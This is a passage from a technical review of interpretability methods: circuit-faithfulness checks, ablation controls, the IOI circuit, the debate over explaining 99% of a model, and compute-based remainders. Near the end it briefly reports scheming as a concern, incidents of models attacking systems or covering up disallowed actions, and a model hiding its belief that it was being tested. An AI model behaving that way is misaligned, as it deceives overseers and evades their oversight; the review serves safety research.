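A kill of 1 means that removing the circuit does as much damage as ablating all the heads. Net also penalises a circuit for damaging other tasks. The table gives averages over five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with small circuits weighted more heavily:

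| Search method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact effect of each head | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is barely better than testing heads one by one. The tuned version has a larger advantage, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues picked the best setting separately for each task and measure, which inflates its results. The method's practical advantage is speed on larger models. In Llama-3.1-8B it took 14–16 minutes on the slowest task, while testing every head took 97 minutes, but it was slower than testing every head on the two smaller models.

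Holding later heads fixed didn't reliably help the search either. It lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama, and in Qwen3 it improved the net score but lowered the other two. So the correction that makes sense of the name movers didn't produce better circuits overall in the same model, perhaps because removing sets of heads already deals with much of the problem.

MAttr, which trains for performance with everything else ablated, comes close to JuntaLearner on faithfulness but is well behind on kill.

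### Damage to other tasks

A circuit can pass a removal test because it contains components that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions.

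They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the top 10% of parts. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these. They then set it to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts, both for its own task and for the other five. They did all this twice, once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons. These are the results with EAP-IG as the search method:

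| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity: extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent but hardly specific. For example, removing the addition circuit damaged another task about as much as removing that task's own circuit did. Neuron circuits were specific but hardly consistent, although removing the neuron circuit for IOI had no effect on IOI. A second search method, RelP, gave the same contrast, with gaps of 5.4 points for heads and MLPs and 26.8 points for neurons. The contrast also held when removed components were replaced with averages instead of zeros.

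Most of the overlap comes from MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were whole MLPs. Removing an entire MLP may damage the model so badly that it does worse on every task, whatever the circuit was for. Li and Subramani's results are therefore weaker evidence against circuits made only of attention heads, like the one for IOI. Such circuits affect other tasks too, but much less than their own. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' study, which used only heads, the difference between kill and net implies that the average damage to other tasks was 0.17 under JuntaLearner's default settings, compared with 0.65 for the circuit's own task.

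The low consistency of neuron circuits is also hard to interpret, because the top 10% of neurons includes more than 20,000 per prompt, and many of them probably matter very little. However, neuron circuits were still less consistent than circuits of heads and MLPs when a smaller percentage of neurons was kept. The few neurons that do recur across prompts are important, since removing them does much more damage than removing random ones.

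Finding the same components repeatedly isn't, on its own, evidence that a circuit matters. For Boolean logic, the same heads and MLPs kept recurring, but removing them reduced accuracy only slightly more than removing a random set did.

### Random circuits and formal tests

Removing any large set of parts will do some damage, so a removal score needs a control. Li and Subramani draw a random set from outside the circuit with the same numbers of heads and MLPs as the circuit, and count only the damage beyond what removing the random set causes. Matching the types matters because removing a random set made up mostly of heads would do less damage and make the circuit look unusually important.

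Shi and colleagues turn comparisons like this into statistical tests. To test faithfulness, they generate 100 random circuits from paths that run from the input to the output, so that information can flow through them. They then test whether the candidate is more faithful than at least 90% of all such circuits. At the 5% significance level, it has to beat at least 96 of the 100. They also compare the damage from removing the candidate with the damage from removing random circuits of the same size. The IOI circuit passes whether the random circuits come from its complement or from the whole model.

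These are low bars. If a task depends on one essential edge, most small random circuits will lack it and fail, and any circuit that has it can win easily. Shi and colleagues therefore add three stricter tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit should beat the model on about half the prompts (40–60% with their settings).
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the intact model's score.
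- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researcher has added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a toy model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, in a toy model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI and Greater-Than, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

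Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant violation, which is more likely with few prompts. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss real violations. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that falls 1% short on every prompt fails, while one that is far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes.

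The IOI circuit fails this minimality test even though it met Wang and colleagues' criterion. About 20% of its edges can be removed with little effect on its faithfulness, and for Greater-Than the figure is around 50%. The results differ partly because Shi and colleagues test edges, not heads, and partly because they remove each edge from the otherwise intact circuit, while Wang and colleagues may remove other parts first. An edge into a backup head can look unnecessary when it is removed alone but necessary once other parts are gone. Pruning a circuit until every edge matters by itself could therefore remove its backups and make it less complete.

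### Why different circuits can score equally well

Redundancy can quickly multiply the number of faithful circuits. Suppose a task has three steps, and the model has two interchangeable heads for each. Choosing one head per step gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different circuits, all with a faithfulness of 100%, but only the set of all six heads is complete. No head belongs to all eight circuits, and removing any single head from the model doesn't change its performance on the task.

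Circuits found in real networks can also differ for other reasons. If a circuit only has to reach a threshold such as "at least 85%", a researcher can swap one minor part for another, and can include or leave out pairs of parts whose effects cancel. Different search methods also find different circuits. In Li and Subramani's study, the circuits of heads and MLPs that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

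Low overlap doesn't always mean that the model has several mechanisms. *ScrubID* (Uyar, 2026) compared equally small IOI circuits in GPT-2 small that all came within 10% of the model's behaviour. On average, the two most different circuits in a run overlapped by about 0.64. But the circuits contained an average of 124 of the model's 156 heads and MLPs, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.66. The search excluded so few components that we can learn almost nothing from the disagreement about how GPT-2 small does the task.

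To tell whether two circuits are real alternatives, a researcher can remove each from the model separately and then remove both together. If performance collapses only when both are removed, each circuit can compensate for the loss of the other, and a complete account should include both. If removing the first makes performance collapse and removing the second has no effect, the second probably works only under the conditions of the faithfulness test.

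### Which checks to run first

Most of these checks take little extra work once the code for measuring faithfulness exists. In the table, one evaluation means running all the test prompts once.

| Order | Check | Approximate cost | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove the circuit from the model | 1 evaluation | Backups and parallel routes |
| 2 | Keep, then remove, random circuits of the same size and make-up | 200 evaluations for 100 circuits | A score that almost any circuit would get |
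| 3 | Remove each class and some random subsets from both circuit and model | 2 evaluations per subset | Missing parts |
| 4 | Remove each part, then groups of parts, from the circuit | 1 evaluation per part or group | Unnecessary parts |
| 5 | Remove the circuit and run other tasks | 1 evaluation per task | General-purpose machinery |
| 6 | Repeat the search with new prompts and a second method | 1 full search each | Other circuits that score as well |
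| 7 | Search for the subset with the largest mismatch | Hundreds of evaluations | Gaps that random subsets miss |

The removal test comes first because it can show in one run that the circuit is missing half of the mechanism. If the model can still do the task without the circuit, the next step is to repeat the search with the circuit ablated, which is how Wang and colleagues found the backup heads. It makes sense to look for missing parts before unnecessary ones, since a part can seem useless until the researcher knows what it backs up. After any change to the circuit, its faithfulness needs to be measured again on prompts that weren't used to make the change.

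All seven checks are practical for a model the size of GPT-2 small. Each of Uyar's searches for IOI took five or six minutes on one workstation GPU. In a much larger model, the repeated searches and the last check may take too much compute, but the first three checks are still practical, and a paper that claims to have found the mechanism for a task should include them. A paper that claims removing the circuit would disable one behaviour and leave others alone also needs to include the fifth check.

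## Interpreting the unexplained remainder

With the other heads ablated, Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit falls 0.46 short of GPT-2 small's logit difference of 3.56, a remainder of 13%. This remainder is a difference between two scores, and it can be much larger or smaller than the share of the mechanism that researchers have missed.

### Why a 13% remainder isn't 13% of the mechanism

Some parts of a model reduce the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, so effects outside the circuit can partly cancel. If the heads outside the circuit add 0.46 to the logit difference, the remainder is 13%. The remainder is also 13% if some of those heads add 2.46 and others subtract 2, even though each of these opposing effects is much larger than 0.46.

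The remainder depends on how a circuit's parts interact. Suppose a model scores 4 when parts A and B both work, and 0 otherwise. A researcher who has found only A measures a remainder of 100% despite knowing half the mechanism. If either part alone were enough to score 4, the remainder would be 0%.

In GPT-2 small, for example, the Negative Name Movers lower the score of a name that earlier heads have predicted. The amount they subtract depends on how strongly the regular Name Movers predict that name, so neither group contributes a fixed share of the logit difference. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) ablated the regular Name Movers and found that the two Negative ones accounted for 39% of the later heads' compensation, mostly because they had less to suppress.

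The ablation also does damage of its own. In Li and Janson's tests, such damage accounted for most of the harm from mean-ablating a typical component. They ablated one component at a time and used a different output measure, so we can't subtract the same share from the 13%, but some of the 0.46 may well be unrelated to missing heads.

The remainder can also understate how much is unexplained. The MLPs ran normally throughout the IOI test, so anything researchers don't understand about them is counted in the 87% rather than in the remainder. Any mistakes in the heads' labels are also counted in the 87%.

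### Finding out where a remainder comes from

Different causes of a remainder respond to different experiments:

| Possible source | Experiment | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| A few missing parts | Restore the ablated parts one at a time, then in groups | A handful of parts close most of the gap |
| Many small contributions | The same | The gap closes gradually, and no part matters much |
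| Parts that oppose each other | The same, noting the direction of each change | Some parts raise the score and others lower it |
| Damage from the substitute values | Change the ablation | The gap shrinks under a less disruptive substitute |
| Later components that can't handle the altered input | Retrain the rest of the model around the circuit | A little retraining closes the gap, but not for a random circuit |
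| A different mechanism on some prompts, or a wrong label | Inspect the worst prompts | The failures have something in common |

The natural first step is to restore parts left out of the circuit, which is how Ye and colleagues found six heads missing from their off-by-one circuit. Parts that only work together will look useless when restored one at a time, so restoring groups matters too. If three parts each close 0.05 of the gap alone but 0.40 together, most of their combined effect comes from interaction.

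Changing the ablation can mislead if the new substitute carries task information, as Wang and colleagues' first reference prompts did.

Retraining results are the hardest to interpret. The researcher freezes the circuit, keeps the ablation in place, and trains the remaining weights so that later components adapt to the unusual values they receive. But those weights could also relearn the task, which would leave even a bad circuit with a small remainder. The retraining therefore has to be brief, and the researcher should also repeat it with a random circuit of the same size.

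Researchers can inspect the worst prompts without new runs if they have the scores for individual prompts. McDougall and colleagues found their best clues about a single head this way, and both sides of a later debate used that head as their example.

### One head, explained at 77% and at 25%

The head is one of the IOI circuit's two Negative Name Movers. McDougall and colleagues concluded that it performs copy suppression on ordinary web text. For example, in "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely.

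To measure how much of the head this explains, they removed everything else it does. They replaced what the head copies from each earlier word with an average, unless the word was among the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From those words, they kept only the effect of lowering the word's own score. They then calculated

share explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head ablated)

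where D is the average KL divergence from the full model's output. The result was 76.9%. The zero point is the model with this one head's direct output at its mean, so the figure is a share of one head's direct effect on the output, not of the model's performance. The restriction on attention alone gave 95.2% and the restriction on output alone gave 81.1%. Their product is 77.2%, so the errors compound much as they did for the induction heads.

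Other reasonable tests gave quite different figures for the same head:

| Test | Share explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Average change in loss | 82% |
| Average absolute change in loss | 45% |
| KL divergence, with a more specific account of attention | 25% |
| The same, after corrections | 61% |

The 82% and 45% figures differ because the head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, and errors in opposite directions cancel only in the plain average.

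In the more specific account, the head's attention depends only on how strongly the model is predicting each earlier word. This account scored 25%. McDougall and colleagues looked at the worst failures and saw that it was missing proper nouns and related words. For example, the head suppresses "prison" when the text contains "prisons". They widened the account to include related words and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, which raised the score to 61%. Much of the remainder therefore had a pattern they could find. But the correction includes about 100,000 fitted numbers, two for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so it is hard to say how much of the gain reflects understanding.

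The 76.9% also looks less impressive because many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50% when McDougall and colleagues applied the restrictions to them as a control, though none scored as high.

### The argument for explaining 99%

In a 2023 dialogue titled *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research discussed this head with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had supervised the work. Nanda described the work as the best existing account of what a component does across all kinds of text, and gave a figure of 77%, or 30–40% under a more specific explanation. The paper's own figures for the more specific explanation are the 25% and 61% above. Greenblatt and Shlegeris did not regard 30–40% as a complete explanation, and asked why a figure around 50% for a single component should count as progress.

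They argue that faithfulness percentages on ordinary text are high for uninteresting reasons. A model with its components ablated predicts text extremely badly, so simple statistics about which words are common and which words tend to follow others recover most of the loss. By this measure, even GPT-2 small achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over an ablated model. An explanation could therefore score very well while covering only what much weaker models can also do.

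They estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 performs like GPT-3.5 if it recovers less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement over a baseline of word or word-pair frequencies on web text, though they said the numbers needed double-checking. Weaker models presumably lack the abilities that make an advanced model dangerous. If so, an explanation at 90% might cover only parts of the model that were never a safety concern, and scheming (a model secretly working against its developers) could be in the rest. They put the bar for explanations of large models at about 99%.

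Nanda suggested measuring the share of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 instead. The reply was that this only rescales the same measure, and everyone would still have to agree on how high the percentage should be.

### What a lost percentage costs in training compute

A scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its size and training data, makes it possible to check the 98%. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted a law that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022:

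L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that remains however large the model and its training data become. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. If developers always divide their compute between size and data in the best way, the loss above E shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −γ, where γ = αβ / (α + β). An explanation with loss X, for a model with loss M, then performs like a model trained with this share of the original compute:

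((M − E) / (X − E))^(1/γ)

Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. If predicting from word frequencies alone gives a loss 5 higher than that of a model this size, an explanation that recovers 98% of that difference has a loss 0.1 higher than the model's.

| | Besiroglu and colleagues' fit | Hoffmann and colleagues' fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.8172 | 1.6934 |
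| A, α | 482.01, 0.3478 | 406.4, 0.3392 |
| B, β | 2085.43, 0.3658 | 410.7, 0.2849 |
| γ | 0.178 | 0.155 |
| Model's predicted loss | 1.974 | 1.921 |
| Compute share at 99.9% recovered | 84% | 87% |
| Compute share at 99% recovered | 21% | 28% |
| Compute share at 98% recovered | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| Compute share at 90% recovered | 0.03% | 0.05% |

With the newer fit, the 98% explanation performs like a model trained with (0.157 / 0.257)^5.61 = 6.3% of the compute. That makes a drop of one model generation plausible, but we can't check the comparison because OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Even 99% is a fairly lenient standard on this scale, because a 99% explanation performs like a model trained with about a quarter of the compute.

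The newer fit is better because Hoffmann and colleagues' optimiser stopped too early, which also made their uncertainty look too small. Their interval for β / (α + β), which is multiplied by α to give γ, was only 0.001 wide. Besiroglu and colleagues' interval is about 0.05 wide, and *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) got a width of about 0.045 by decoding the original figure independently. Across the 0.05 range, with α fixed, the 6.3% ranges from 5.4% to 7.1%.

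The exponent matters less than E. If E moves by one standard error (0.03) in either direction, with the model's loss held at 1.974, a 98% explanation keeps 3.8% or 9.0% of the compute. The zero point matters even more. If the baseline's loss is 3 above the model's instead of 5, a 98% explanation raises the loss by only 0.06 and keeps 16% of the compute. These ranges are rough because the fitted constants depend on each other, but a 90% explanation does poorly under any plausible choice.

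A given rise in loss is also worse when the model's loss was lower to begin with. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq argued this about sparse autoencoders, saying that going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually left a model performing as if it had been trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Nanda agreed in a reply, but noted that the right scaling curve for a particular model is usually hard to find, and preferred to report the plain change in loss.

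### The argument for partial explanations

Nanda called the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but didn't accept the 99% bar. Nanda thinks an explanation that covers only an important part or the gist may still be useful. Nanda also expects models to consist largely of boring heuristics that interact in messy ways, and so would be surprised if even someone who understood everything of interest reached 99%.

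Some of the lost performance may also come from the ablation itself. A mean or resampled value can disrupt the scaling between layers, or remove one of two heads whose effects normally cancel. Greenblatt and Shlegeris's side asked why anyone should blame the ablation when the explanation might be wrong in some important way. Nanda was open, in principle, to retraining the rest of the model around an explanation, or fitting a linear function on top of it, to separate the two causes. This disagreement is the easier one to settle, because experiments like those in the table of sources can show how much of a particular remainder comes from the ablation.

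Nanda also argued that much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from a 1% improvement everywhere. Average loss doesn't show whether an explanation's errors are concentrated in such places. An explanation that adds 0.1 to the loss on every token has the same average as one that is perfect on 98% of tokens and adds 5 on the other 2%. If Nanda is right, researchers could study the crucial places directly without explaining the whole model. But a high percentage of loss recovered would also be less reassuring, since an explanation could reach 98% while missing every one of those places.

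How much of a model researchers need to explain seems to depend on what they want to conclude. One convincing example is enough as evidence of deception, and a partial explanation might lead to it, but ruling deception out requires explaining nearly everything. Nanda accepted that this applies to proposals to list all of a model's features and check that none is deceptive, and thought they would need to explain something like 99.9% of the model.

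### Narrow tasks and ordinary text

The compute argument applies directly only to loss on ordinary text, because scaling laws describe that loss. No published law relates training compute to the logit difference on IOI, so the formula doesn't apply to the IOI circuit's 87%, and the table doesn't show that the circuit explains almost nothing.

The case for wanting 99% is also weaker on a narrow task. On web text, word frequencies and basic grammar inflate every score. On IOI, both candidate answers are names that fit the sentence equally well, so most of this inflation cancels out of the logit difference. A score of 87% on IOI, or Variengien's 50% and 22% under stricter tests, measures how much of the one choice researchers set out to explain is reproduced by the circuit. These scores are much less informative about the rest of the model, or about abilities that GPT-2 small doesn't have.

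A narrow task can still test for advanced abilities if weaker models fail at it. In the dialogue's example, GPT-4 solves 50% of a set of interview-level programming problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%. An explanation of GPT-4 that solved 40% would have to include something GPT-3.5 lacks, even though it recovered only two thirds of the gap between the two models. Greenblatt and Shlegeris agreed that this would be impressive but expected finding such an explanation to be about as hard as explaining 98% of web text, because writing programs draws on so much of the model. Nanda was somewhat more hopeful about multiple-choice questions that small models can't answer.

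### Changes of direction since 2023

Shlegeris soon became more pessimistic, writing in early 2024 that interpretability research would not be able to produce very faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models, and that nobody had ever done so. On this view, measuring faithfulness no longer matters much, and people who use model internals should test whether their techniques help with a practical task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with measurements. Shlegeris regretted that Redwood had worked on interpretability at all, but was glad that causal scrubbing had helped persuade them to stop.

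*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by results.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding how models work by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully understanding models has proved difficult, but most of Lindsey's reasons concern current safety needs. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. After several incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to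 cover up disallowed actions, investigators also wanted to know what the models had been "thinking". The change is therefore only weak evidence that fuller explanations are impossible.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of Anthropic's newer methods, in which one language model turns another's internal activity into a written description and a third tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. These findings were useful without anyone having to explain 99% of the model. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed the findings with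 other methods.

### Work that still aims at fuller accounts

Other researchers are still trying to explain whole models, and some now report the unexplained remainder in units of compute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), from the company Goodfire, splits the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces called subcomponents. About 10,000 subcomponents are in use, and the model needs an average of 205 at each token. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for a given token, and the researchers test the decomposition by switching off the unimportant ones.

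Braun and colleagues then find the point in the model's own training when it had the same loss as the reduced version, which avoids the need for a scaling law. The table also gives the ordinary percentage of loss recovered, where 0% is the loss of a uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens (10.83).

| What stays on | Loss | Loss recovered | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
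| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82% |
| Important ones, with the rest turned down by random amounts | 2.84 | 98.4% | 27% |
| Every one with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8% |

The unexplained remainder is under 4% on one scale but 92% when measured in training compute. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports the only comparable figure that Braun and colleagues found. When an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced a single layer's activity in GPT-4, the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Braun and colleagues' method covers nearly the whole model, but their model is tiny, and the same rise in loss would correspond to a much greater reduction in compute for a larger one. Their model's loss rose by 0.31, from 2.71 to 3.02. By Besiroglu and colleagues'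 fit, that rise would put the Chinchilla-sized model at the loss expected from about 0.2% of its training compute.

The result also depends on how the unimportant pieces are turned down. When an algorithm searched for the most damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320. Braun and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to withstand every such attack, but a figure like 27% applies only to random combinations. It also measures how well the pieces reproduce the model when they run, not how well people can describe what the pieces do.

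In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a different obstacle to a full account. They rewrote a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters as 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Some of these connections are useless or harmful by-products of fitting many features into a small space. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. A remainder made up of such connections wouldn't need explaining, because the model would predict text at least as well without them.

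Turner and colleagues found that removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, while removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. They also estimated that preserving 90% of the total benefit to the model's predictions requires 2.43% of the connections, or about 8 million. Preserving 99% requires 13.6%, or about 45 million, which is over 15 times the number of parameters in the original model. These estimates come from a random sample and ignore interactions between connections, but they show how much the last few percent can lengthen an explanation. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of units would help more than a better way to choose which connections to remove.

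Two other Goodfire publications are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are already understandable and that researchers misread much of the early evidence against this. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models are sparse, and that short descriptions fit them and help predict when they fire. A response by the blogger testingthewaters, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%.

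In a model with Chinchilla's loss, a 2.9% rise would be about 0.06. By the newer fit, a model trained with roughly 17% of the compute would have that higher loss. That would be a good result for so much pruning, but the remaining 8% of activations still come from the real neurons. To find out how much the descriptions explain, researchers would have to replace those activations with values predicted from the descriptions and measure the loss again.
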